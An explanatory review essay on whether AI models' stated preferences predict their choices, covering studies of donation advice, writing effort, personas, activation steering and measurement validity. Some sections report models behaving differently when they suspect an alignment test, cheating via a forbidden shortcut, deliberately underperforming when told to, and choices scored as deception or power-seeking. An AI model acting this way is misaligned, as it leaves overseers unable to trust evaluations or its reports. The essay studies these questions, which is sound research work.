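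Two features of the method limit how far the advice result applies to ordinary use. Models often refused to choose between entities, so the researchers made them begin their replies with a statement of compliance. They instructed one developer's models to do this and prefilled the other's replies, meaning they wrote the opening themselves. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum to measure automatic responses. The correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 therefore describe quick advice that models were pushed into giving, and a model that reasons first might advise differently.

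The refusal results come from runs without the compliance statements, so they are closer to what users would see. Models' reasons for refusing also varied with preference. When three of the models refused to advise on the entities they liked most, they called the donation a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For the entities they liked least, they did so 51% to 61% of the time, and more often said they had to stay neutral. Someone reading a single refusal could not see this pattern.

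### Rewards that did not improve the work

The models may also have already been doing their best on the reading and agentic tasks, in which case preferences could not have made them try harder. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post summarising a study by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, offers some evidence for this. It reports that telling models to give their "absolute best effort" did not raise their scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

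Zhou and Ackerman therefore looked for tasks on which the quality of a model's work could vary, and chose persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Their paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, covers seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices about policies and about saving the lives of people and animals. These utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

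Each model then entered a writing competition. In one task, the researchers asked for an essay arguing that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and told the model that if the essay won, a sponsor would pay for work expected to save 60 giant pandas. For each task, they compared what the model wrote when offered an outcome from the top third of its own ranking with what it wrote when offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also ran three comparisons to check that writing quality could change at all.

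| Difference between the prompts | Text that might win or lose | Win rate, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less-preferred outcome | Written for the preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| With or without an instruction to make the greatest possible effort | Written with the instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | Written as "world-class" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
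| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Written for the harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The first result is consistent with no effect, and the interval rules out an average advantage of more than about four points over an even split. The instruction to try harder gave an advantage of nearly 27 points, so the judges could detect better writing. Larger gaps in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Offering a preferred outcome also did not improve on the ordinary prompt, even though the models could write better essays, as they did when told to try harder.

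The comparisons differ in how much they show about motivation. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a response to "try harder" shows that the quality of the work can change, but not that any *outcome* could change it. The harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, are a better comparison because they appeared in the same part of the prompt as the preferred ones. They show that models took account of what their work would pay for. But developers also train models not to assist with such things, and although the researchers removed outright refusals before judging the writing, poorer writing may be a weak form of refusal.

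Three of the four sets of outcomes concerned lives saved, so most of the less-preferred outcomes were still good, and a conscientious writer might work as hard to save pandas as to save people. But this doesn't explain why models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with no prospect at all. As an exception to the null result, models wrote significantly better for the preferred outcome at the largest gaps in utility, but only when the outcomes were policies. The post attributes this to worse writing for policies the models disliked, not better writing for those they liked. Strongly disliking an outcome might therefore affect what a model does, even if liking one does not.

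### Choosing without trying harder

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that models' coherent choices are not evidence that their preferences "affect their behavior in other contexts". Their experiment supports the narrower claim that these preferences did not make the models write better. A preference can guide choices without affecting effort. A translator may accept novels and turn down advertising whenever she can, yet translate an advertisement just as carefully once she has agreed to do it. Her clients could detect her preference from the jobs she accepts but not from the quality of her work.

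The donation results fit this distinction, since preferences closely tracked advice but had little effect on accuracy. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, because a request for advice invites an opinion, while its prompts explicitly asked models to leave their preferences out. The researchers had models score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, they asked the models to settle a dispute among friends by picking one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's score for an activity correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked that activity.

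Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation to 0.53. The model often checked the time first and then decided which numbers stood for which activity. With a simulated coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Two Claude models showed no bias when they used the most reasoning. The preference scores may have reflected what the models thought best for the friends. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of what was best for the friends. The preference scores usually explained the choices better, but the two sets were too similar to rule out this explanation.

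*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models a shorter or longer version of a task and required them to do the one they picked. At the same length of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The study shows that models choose tasks consistently, but it did not compare these choices with earlier statements, so it does not show that stated preferences predict them. Wang and colleagues call the choices revealed preferences because the model has to do the work. However, it is unknown whether doing 160 temperature conversions instead of 80 leaves a model worse off, as a bad purchase does a shopper.

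*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar et al., 2026) compared what models said about their motivation with what they chose to do. Five models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate sessions they chose between two tasks and carried one out. The higher a model had rated a task relative to the alternative, the more likely it was to choose it. When a model faced the same pair twice and chose the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other on a 100-point scale.

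The ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work, at 0.33 to 0.41, but the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, which a model will do badly however motivated it is. Ackerman raised a similar objection when a reader cited the study under his post. He said he had kept the task fixed in his own experiment because a model's stated liking for a task may already be a forecast of how well it will do it.

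Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by adding a sentence to the prompt. Promising a $1,000 reward for one task made models more likely to choose it, but promises and encouragement did not consistently improve the work. Calling a task meaningless reliably made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman similarly found that good prospects did not improve the quality of the work, while bad ones reduced it.

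Stated preferences don't always predict choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their moves in strategic games. In the games, models gave more weight to their own payoff and less to other players and the environment than their answers suggested. The gap remained in the final round, when there was no future play to plan for, so poor planning alone cannot explain it. Preferences may still affect effort. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that agents worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

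*Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that undesirable preferences of this kind are "likely not a safety concern" because they don't motivate models. That conclusion is too strong, because a preference could do harm just by affecting a model's choices. If a model shortlisting job applicants favoured some nationalities, it could treat people unfairly even if it wrote every rejection letter with equal care.

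### When a general principle and a concrete choice disagree

Gu and colleagues compared the principles that a model endorses with its choices in concrete cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions. They reworded each general question ten times to estimate how often a model endorsed the principle, then measured how often its concrete choices followed it. The deviation is the difference between the two proportions. If a model endorses a principle nine times in ten but follows it in half the concrete cases, the deviation is 0.4.

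The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. They call the concrete choices revealed preferences, but Wang and colleagues object that these choices are still hypothetical because the model has nothing to carry out. The free-text choices in *Utility Engineering* are hypothetical in the same way.

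A model can deviate from a principle it has endorsed without contradicting itself. A GPT model agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to have a self-driving car swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one other person. When swerving would hit two people, it chose not to swerve, and the researchers counted this as a deviation from the principle. But the model had agreed only to sacrifice one life for five, not two. Many people think that killing a bystander is worse than failing to prevent a death, so they could accept killing one person to save five but not killing two. The model's choice not to swerve would contradict the principle only if it had also said that the number of deaths is all that matters.

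In another case, the general question was whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner, and the model answered yes. Playing a man called Peter, it chose the better-looking of two women. Playing a woman called Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the richer of two men. Only the character's sex and the names had changed, yet the model's explanation for Kate's choice cited compatibility and financial stability. This is good evidence that a gender stereotype affected the answer and that the explanation omitted it. It is weaker evidence that the model broke a principle it had stated, because the general question was about how people behave, not what the model values.

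A mismatch between what a model says in general and what it does in a concrete case shows inconsistency when the general statement covers that case and nothing in the case justifies an exception. One of the researchers' general questions is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. A model that says yes, but always completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" and one about an engineer with "he", is not following its own principle, because neither sentence indicates the person's sex. If the sentence about the nurse also mentioned the nurse's husband and pregnancy, "she" would be a sensible inference.

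The average deviation is also hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues deliberately varied the stakes, roles and social pressures to see what would change an answer. If half their concrete cases contained a good reason for an exception, a sensible model could have a deviation of 0.5. To measure inconsistency, researchers would have to ask people who haven't seen the models' answers which cases the principle covers, then count mismatches only in those cases.

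### Value rankings and risky conduct

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared stated values with choices on a larger scale. Their method, LitmusValues, ranks 16 values by a model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has manipulated its medical test results and must decide whether to hide this so that promising trials can continue. Mahajan and colleagues later also ranked values by models' choices in dilemmas.

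The correlation between how models ranked 16 values in direct questions and in dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, a correlation must be above about 0.5 or below about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so the results suggest that the rankings are unrelated rather than opposed. Forcing an answer may explain some of the mismatch, since Mahajan and colleagues found much closer agreement in many models when the direct questions allowed neutral answers.

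The dilemmas also specify stakes, which the direct questions leave out. A model can reasonably rank privacy low in general and still refuse to leak a patient's records for a small benefit. If many of the dilemmas pair serious breaches of privacy with minor gains for other values, the model will often choose privacy, and the resulting ranking will depend on how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the dilemmas, balanced the stakes.

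Chiu and colleagues then tested whether values could warn of risky conduct. For each value and each type of risk, they calculated a relative risk:

RR = P(risky conduct when the value supports the chosen action) / P(risky conduct when it does not)

A relative risk of 2 means that the risky behaviour is twice as common when the value supports the action. For power-seeking, the relative risk was 0.22 for truthfulness and 2.89 for creativity. Care had a relative risk of 1.69 for deception and 1.98 for privacy violations, which suggests that a value that sounds harmless can accompany risky choices.

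The value and the risk are both labels on the same action, so these figures don't show that a value measured in one setting predicts conduct in another. When a model chooses to hide falsified results to protect patients, that choice can count as both care and deception. The link between care and deception may come largely from dilemmas in which caring for someone requires a lie.

The same researchers came closer to testing prediction when they compared models' value rankings with their scores on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models can be led into harmful behaviour, such as helping with cybercrime or biological weapons. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy or truthfulness higher in the dilemmas tended to score as safer (correlations of 0.51 and 0.43), while those that ranked care higher tended to score as less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with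 safety scores, when chance alone would produce about one.

This correlation supports using the dilemmas to decide which models need closer checks. It does not mean that making a model care less would make it safer, because a developer's safety training could affect both the model's choices in the dilemmas and its HarmBench score. The correlation is also between models, as Slama and colleagues point out, so it does not show which requests a particular model will refuse. Because the rankings came from choices in dilemmas, the result does not show that directly stated values predict behaviour either, and Chiu and colleagues collected those for only two models.

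### Values in everyday tasks

Researchers can also observe what models do in ordinary tasks without mentioning values. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) gave 30 such tasks to six models and 100 people in the United States. Three quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, while most of the models rarely did. When asked to work out a restaurant bill with a tip, GPT-3.5 regularly added less than 10%, while people and Gemini added nearly 20% on average. All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks.

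That comparison treats 100 runs of one model like 100 different people. If a shopper always buys from the farmers' market, asking her 100 times would produce 100 purchases there. That is significantly more than the 75 in the human sample, even though she makes the most common choice. A significant difference may just mean that a model's choices vary less than a population's. The low tips are better evidence that the model differs from people, because a typical American diner would not leave them.

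It is also hard to identify a value from a single act. A model that buys the cheaper fruit may care little for local farmers, or it may be careful with someone else's money. Telling it that the user has plenty to spend would help separate these explanations. Arunasalam and colleagues did not ask the models about their values, so the study can't show whether stated values would have predicted the purchases. Adding such questions in separate conversations would make the study a good test of this, because its tasks resemble a values questionnaire much less than donation advice does.

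### Whose conduct a statement predicts

Even when a model's statements about itself match its behaviour, they may describe AI models in general rather than that model in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, across the subjects of an academic exam. The researchers checked whether each model could predict in which subjects it would do this more often.

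When models were given only a description of the situation, their forecasts of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But their forecasts for "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28, and other models' forecasts about *themselves* had a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behaviour. The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Models forecast rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

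A model that can't predict its own behaviour might still act on its preferences, but the comparison with other models is useful for testing both predictions and preferences. In the donation study, researchers could check whether one model's stated preferences predict a second model's advice as well as the second model's own do. If so, the second model's stated ranking would still help predict what users will hear, but it would be poor evidence of a value system particular to that model.

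## Whether the answer belongs to the model, a character or the test

Even if a model's stated preferences predicted its own behaviour well and other models' behaviour badly, it would still be unclear what those preferences belong to. A Grok model that always picks Elon Musk as its favourite person would probably pick someone else if a prompt told it to answer as a critic of the technology industry. Its preference for Musk could belong to the whole network, to the assistant that xAI trained it to present, or to a character that the prompt suggested. This matters for prediction because it determines which changes to the prompt should leave the preference in place.

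### Three possible holders of a preference

A developer can turn a program that continues text into a chatbot by placing before the user's message a short script that describes a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would say. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) infer that a chatbot is always playing a role.

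Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one, and then give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user has it reveal the object several times from the same point in the game, it may name different objects. Similarly, they think that a range of characters fits the conversation at any point, and that each reply narrows the range. On this account, a character can appear to have preferences, but the underlying model has no preferences and no "true authentic voice".

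The argument concerns models before assistant training, and that training considerably narrows the range of characters. The paper acknowledges that the game also goes differently if the chatbot can record an object in a hidden monologue before answering. Current reasoning models do something similar.

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), extends the idea to trained assistants. According to the paper, a network learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, preferences belong mainly to the Assistant, much as ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor who plays him.

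Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to further them. At the other, it might run the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, with no aims at all. In an intermediate case they describe, training the network to keep users engaged gives it a simple mechanism for switching to whichever character keeps the user talking. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it, and a questionnaire answered by one character would not reveal this.

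These views lead to different expectations about what happens when the prompt changes.

| Holder of the preference | When a prompt assigns another character | When the model continues text outside the assistant's replies |
|---|---|---|
| The network as a whole | The preference should still affect choices | It should still affect the text |
| The trained default assistant | It should weaken or disappear | It should disappear |
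| A character produced by the prompt | It should change to suit the new character | It should depend on who is speaking |

If a model expresses the same preference while playing two different characters, that is informative about the network only if the characters would be expected to disagree. Most characters would rather save a child than a kayak, so finding this preference in both a nurse and a pirate wouldn't show that it belongs to the network.

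### Evidence from choices and internal activations

Marks and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text outside the assistant's replies. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model had to do. One was a probability puzzle, among the tasks the model chose most often in earlier tests. The other was a request for help in harming a city's population, among the tasks it chose least. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the *user's* voice. In 88% of continuations the coin assigned the puzzle, and in 1% it assigned the harmful request. The imbalance appeared across 50 versions of the message, whereas the base version of the model usually gave both results a probability of about 50%.

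The assistant's preferences therefore affected text in which the assistant was not speaking. This counts against the strict view that the preferences belong only to that character, but it doesn't establish that the network has aims. The researchers point out that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer.

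The result may also have more to do with avoiding harm than with preference. The same model always changed the subject when given the start of instructions for making a biological weapon, even outside a dialogue, so it may avoid leading into harmful text of any kind. Pairing two harmless tasks, where the model usually chooses one over the other, would better test whether its subtler preferences carry over too.

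Most text that a model produces outside dialogues looks quite different from what it produces in them. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and produced more of the file. They consider this evidence against the idea that the network behind the assistant has consistent aims, because they typically see no more sign of such aims in this kind of text than in base models.

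In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default assistant in the internal activations of three open models. They had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant, which lay close to one end of this scale. In the one model whose base version they could examine, the scale was nearly the same before assistant training, which suggests that the assistant draws on human characters the network had already learned, such as consultants and coaches.

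The models stayed near the assistant's end during coding and practical questions, but conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models to the assistant only loosely. This is a problem for preference research, because a long interview about what a model wants can cause the same drift. Its later answers may come from a somewhat different character than the one people meet when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. A single forced choice in a new conversation carries much less of this risk.

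In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether different characters share the same internal representation of preference. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices using the method from *Utility Engineering*. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from each model's activations. For Gemma's default assistant, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.867 with the utilities of tasks not used to train it.

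The researchers then prompted Gemma to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's. If the probe had detected only what the assistant would like, its scores should have correlated with the evil character's preferences at about that level, but the correlation was 0.243. Gemma therefore seems to represent a task as good in partly the same way for both characters, even though they favour different tasks. The overlap is modest, since the probe's scores account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil character's preferences.

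Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. The researchers took the direction in Gemma's activations that the probe had learned from the assistant, added it to one task and subtracted it from the other. Across six characters, the average probability of choosing a task was about 5% when they subtracted the direction from it and about 95% when they added it. This goes further than the probes in *Utility Engineering* because it shows that the representation can affect choices as well as accompany them. In open-ended conversations, adding the same direction seemed to make the evil character more evil, which is hard to explain if the direction stands for the assistant's own values.

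Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences that every character tended towards. In Gemma at least, the network appears to represent different characters' preferences in a common way, while the active character largely determines what those preferences are. The finding may not extend to larger models. Changing activations in this way had no comparable effect in Qwen, and a probe trained on Qwen's default assistant could not predict the preferences of a version that the researchers had trained, rather than prompted, to be sadistic.

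On this evidence, a claim that "GPT-4o prefers X" is usually best read as a claim about GPT-4o's default assistant. That is still a substantial claim, because most users talk to the default assistant. But it doesn't cover other characters a customer might have the model play, such as a flirtatious companion or a ruthless negotiator.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If the prompt determined the character completely, a model told to answer as a person from Japan should give typically Japanese answers. Khan and colleagues tested this with the 180 survey questions from their experiment on option order. They prompted five models to answer from the perspective of each of 15 countries and measured how much the answers differed from those of people in that country. They tried an existing prompt for cultural role play and another that software had optimised using half of the questions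 and the human answers to them.

With the existing prompt, the average distance between models and human populations was 6.14 times the average distance between human populations, and with the optimised prompt it was 1.94 times. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. The researchers conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's views than a model told to represent that nation.

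The optimised prompt may have worked better than this suggests. If the benchmark is again national averages, few individual citizens would come close to it. On the scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, so two countries are about 0.16 apart on a typical question. If individuals vary around their own country's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, a real citizen would be about 0.3 from that average, or 1.9 times the distance between countries. A model with a ratio of 1.94 could therefore be imitating one plausible citizen quite well.

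The ratio of 6.14, by contrast, seems too large, because six times 0.16 is nearly the full length of the scale. The models would have had to answer nearly every question at almost the opposite extreme from every country, which is hard to believe. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring, unless the paper calculated the two figures on different scales. The experiment still gives no sign that a prompt reliably produces a nation's views, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

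Failing to imitate a country also doesn't show that a model has no outlook of its own. An actor who can't manage a Scottish accent still has an accent, which may be why the attempt fails. A model might fail to match Japanese respondents' answers because its default views influence every role it plays, or because its answers are erratic. To tell these apart, a researcher could compare the model's answers for each country with its answers when no country is assigned. If the Japanese and Nigerian answers both stayed close to the unassigned ones, that would be evidence for a default outlook.

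In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 random personas specifying details such as age, religion, occupation and country. Answering as each persona, the models completed two questionnaires about morals and values on six-point scales. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grgur Kovač and colleagues as earlier evidence that the values models express stay stable across many variations of the prompt.

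On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option, whichever persona it was playing. For each moral subject, the researchers measured this concentration with an inertia index:

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they spread over the six options. The index is 0 if the model chooses all the options equally often and 1 if it always gives the same answer. Answers split evenly between two options would score 0.61. The index was 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for avoiding harm, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity.

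Some values did change with the persona. Among the models for which the researchers could analyse religion, the average tradition score rose from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christian ones. Religion had only a small effect on universalism, a value close to fairness and care for others. Models also ranked the values in nearly the same order with and without personas, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98.

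Lee and colleagues infer that models have a default orientation that personas do not override. They repeated the experiment with three separate sets of 200 personas, and the average answers correlated at about 0.99. But a model that imitated every persona perfectly would produce the same result, because large random groups drawn from one population have similar averages.

High concentration is ambiguous too. One item is the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Most people would agree, whatever their age or religion, so a model that imitated them well would also give nearly uniform answers. To show that the model's own values were overriding the persona's, the researchers would need answers from real people who fit the same descriptions. Personas changed the answers about authority and purity more, and the same comparison would show whether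 those changes were as large as the differences between real groups.

The personas were also all ordinary people with no reason to favour cruelty, unlike the evil character in the Gemma experiment. Together the two experiments suggest that a model's concern about harm persists when the persona's age, job and nationality change, but that a prompt can reverse it by asking for a character without that concern.

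### Statements that report a trained policy

Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. If a developer rewards the reply "As an AI, I have no opinions" whenever a user asks about abortion, the model will learn to give it, and may keep giving it even if its advice to users clearly leans to one side. The reply then shows what the developer wanted the model to say about its opinions, but gives little evidence about whether the model's choices follow a pattern.

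Marks and colleagues list several policies a developer could adopt for questions about emotion. The developer could train the model to deny having emotions, to express whichever ones users like best, or to give a set reply that the matter is unclear and that the model was trained to say so. The developer could also do little training on the subject, in which case the model would probably imitate emotional language from its training text. Four models built from the same network could therefore answer questions about emotion in four different ways.

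Training text can produce false self-descriptions even when no policy calls for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and would deliver the goods in person. These statements fit a human character but are untrue of the software. "I enjoy poetry" could come from the same source, though a researcher can at least check whether the model chooses to write poems when it has the option.

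Withholding an opinion differs from denying that one has it. Marks and colleagues compare two ways of training a model to keep its instructions confidential: teaching it to say that it doesn't know, or that it can't say. They predict, based on their theory rather than an experiment, that the first method will make the assistant more willing to lie in general, because the network learns to present the sort of character who would give that answer. The distinction also matters for scoring surveys. If a model declines to state its view on abortion, a researcher who records the midpoint of the scale is wrongly treating the refusal as a neutral view.

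A model can give a false denial while playing an honest character. In another of their examples, a developer trains a generally knowledgeable model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play someone who knows the results and hides them. Or it might switch, for that subject only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. By the same reasoning, a model that denies having political opinions might be switching to a character without any. The denial would be true of that character, but a user could learn little from it about the advice the model gives as its usual character.

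A statement can be true even if training produced it. Training also produces the choices that researchers compare it with. Liu and colleagues, for example, changed models' opinions by training them on survey answers. Researchers could test how closely a model's statements and choices are connected by measuring both before and after a developer trains it to deny having political opinions. If its choices lean politically as much as before, the denial reflects only a policy. If the lean disappears as well, the denial has become a fair description.

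### When a model recognises a test

A model's answer may also depend on whether it suspects that it is being tested. This problem is separate from the question of characters, since the default assistant itself might behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Such suspicion is now common. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

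That figure does not show how often the suspicion changed what the model did, and it makes the effect harder to measure because only about 40 of every 1,000 runs would be left for comparison. Those 40 might also involve unusual scenarios, and the model could have suspected a test in some of them without mentioning it.

Telling models about the test gives more direct evidence. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect. A correct description and an incorrect one moved its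 success rate in opposite directions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports a test of two Claude models in an environment with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one artificial environment. A general notice seemed enough to change Fable 5.2's behaviour, but the added line also hinted at what was being measured. The result is therefore compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a model's idea of a test's purpose matters more than the bare fact of being tested.

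A model's answer to a preference question may depend on what it takes the question to be testing. A question about whether to save ten people in one country or one person in another could look like a test of arithmetic, national bias or willingness to refuse. GPT-4o answered "no preference" in all 330 comparisons on the five-point scale, which would make sense if it took them as a test of bias, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. Researchers could investigate by asking the same question with different stated purposes. If the answers changed to fit the purpose, they would reflect the model's idea of a good test answer more than its view of the two countries.

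Hypothetical framing is a related problem, but a question can be hypothetical without being a test, and a test need not be hypothetical. A user who asks whether a model would rather write poems or code is posing a hypothetical question in ordinary use, while a safety test may give the model a real task and real tools. Someone who compares a questionnaire with observed conduct usually changes both features at once and can't tell which caused a difference. An experiment could separate them by offering the same two tasks in four versions, with the choice either imaginary or binding and with or without a notice that it is a test. If the notice changed the model's choices only when they were imaginary, answers to questionnaires would be suspect, but binding choices might still be a good guide to what the model does in ordinary use.

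## When a narrow result supports its claim

How much evidence researchers need depends on what they want to claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test.

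Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from a construct, which is an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning. For example, how often a model picks a patient from one country over one from another in response to a certain prompt is a criterion, while how much it values their lives is a construct. A claim about a construct needs more evidence, because researchers also have to show that their test measures that quality and not something else, such as a habit of answering "A".

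A test that is too weak for a broad claim may still support a narrower one. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reduces the framework to three questions: what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. These questions are useful for a claim like "the model values lives in country X above lives in country Y", which could mean several things that need very different evidence.

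### Claims that one experiment can support

Suppose a model is asked 200 times whether to save one person in country X or one in country Y, with each country listed first half the time. It picks X in 128 answers. That is 64%, far more than chance would produce if the model had no preference between them. This one experiment is enough to refute the claim that the model never treats nationalities differently.

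Failing to see a behaviour proves much less than seeing it. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 runs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So 300 runs without the behaviour rule out rates much above 1%, but only for the prompts the researchers used.

Researchers also have to show that the behaviour they observed is the behaviour they claim to have found. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with people's) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, but when he reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim did make the signs, but they were poor evidence that he was producing language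 on his own.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same problem in a study that instructed models to give wrong answers on dangerous topics. The models did so, which shows they can underperform when told to, but not that they tend to. Similarly, a forced choice between two countries shows that a prompt can get the model to treat nationalities unequally, but not how often this happens when nobody asks it to choose.

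A narrow experiment can also be the best evidence about a model that is always used the same way. Suppose a charity has a model decide which of two emergency appeals goes at the top of its website, always with the same prompt. The charity can run that prompt on pairs of past appeals, swap the names of the countries and see whether the choices change. It doesn't need to test other wordings, and the test doesn't need a neutral option, because the charity's software requires a choice too. The result stops applying if the prompt or the model changes. Kishore warns that companies update their models without notice, and recommends recording the version and keeping the raw outputs.

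Comparisons between models can be sound even when the absolute figures aren't, because a distortion that affects both models equally cancels out. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that reasoning models and conversational models choose differently between risky options. The researchers repeated the test on four models of each kind with three openings ("You will be provided with", "Here are" and "Please consider"), and the difference remained. A quirk of phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain it, but the openings are too alike to show that the difference would hold in a new format.

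However, distortions don't always cancel. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems with hostile prompts, argues that using the same procedure on two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Suppose one developer has trained its model to answer "no preference" on sensitive subjects and another has not. On a five-point scale, the second model will look more biased, even if both lean equally when they have to choose a side. Comparisons between training stages have the same problem, because a version that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions may handle the answer format differently. A claim that one model favours X more than another does is much safer if the models rank in the same order with and without a midpoint on the scale, and in at least one task that isn't a questionnaire.

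### One sentence at four strengths

"The model values lives in country X above lives in country Y" could stand for any of these claims:

1. When this prompt required a choice between saving one person in X and one in Y, the model chose X in 64% of 200 answers, half of them in each order.
2. When the model has to choose between equal numbers of people, it tends to choose X, however the question is worded.
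3. The model would save fewer people in X rather than more people in Y.
4. The model gives more weight to lives in X in its advice, writing and actions, including when nobody asks it to compare the two countries.

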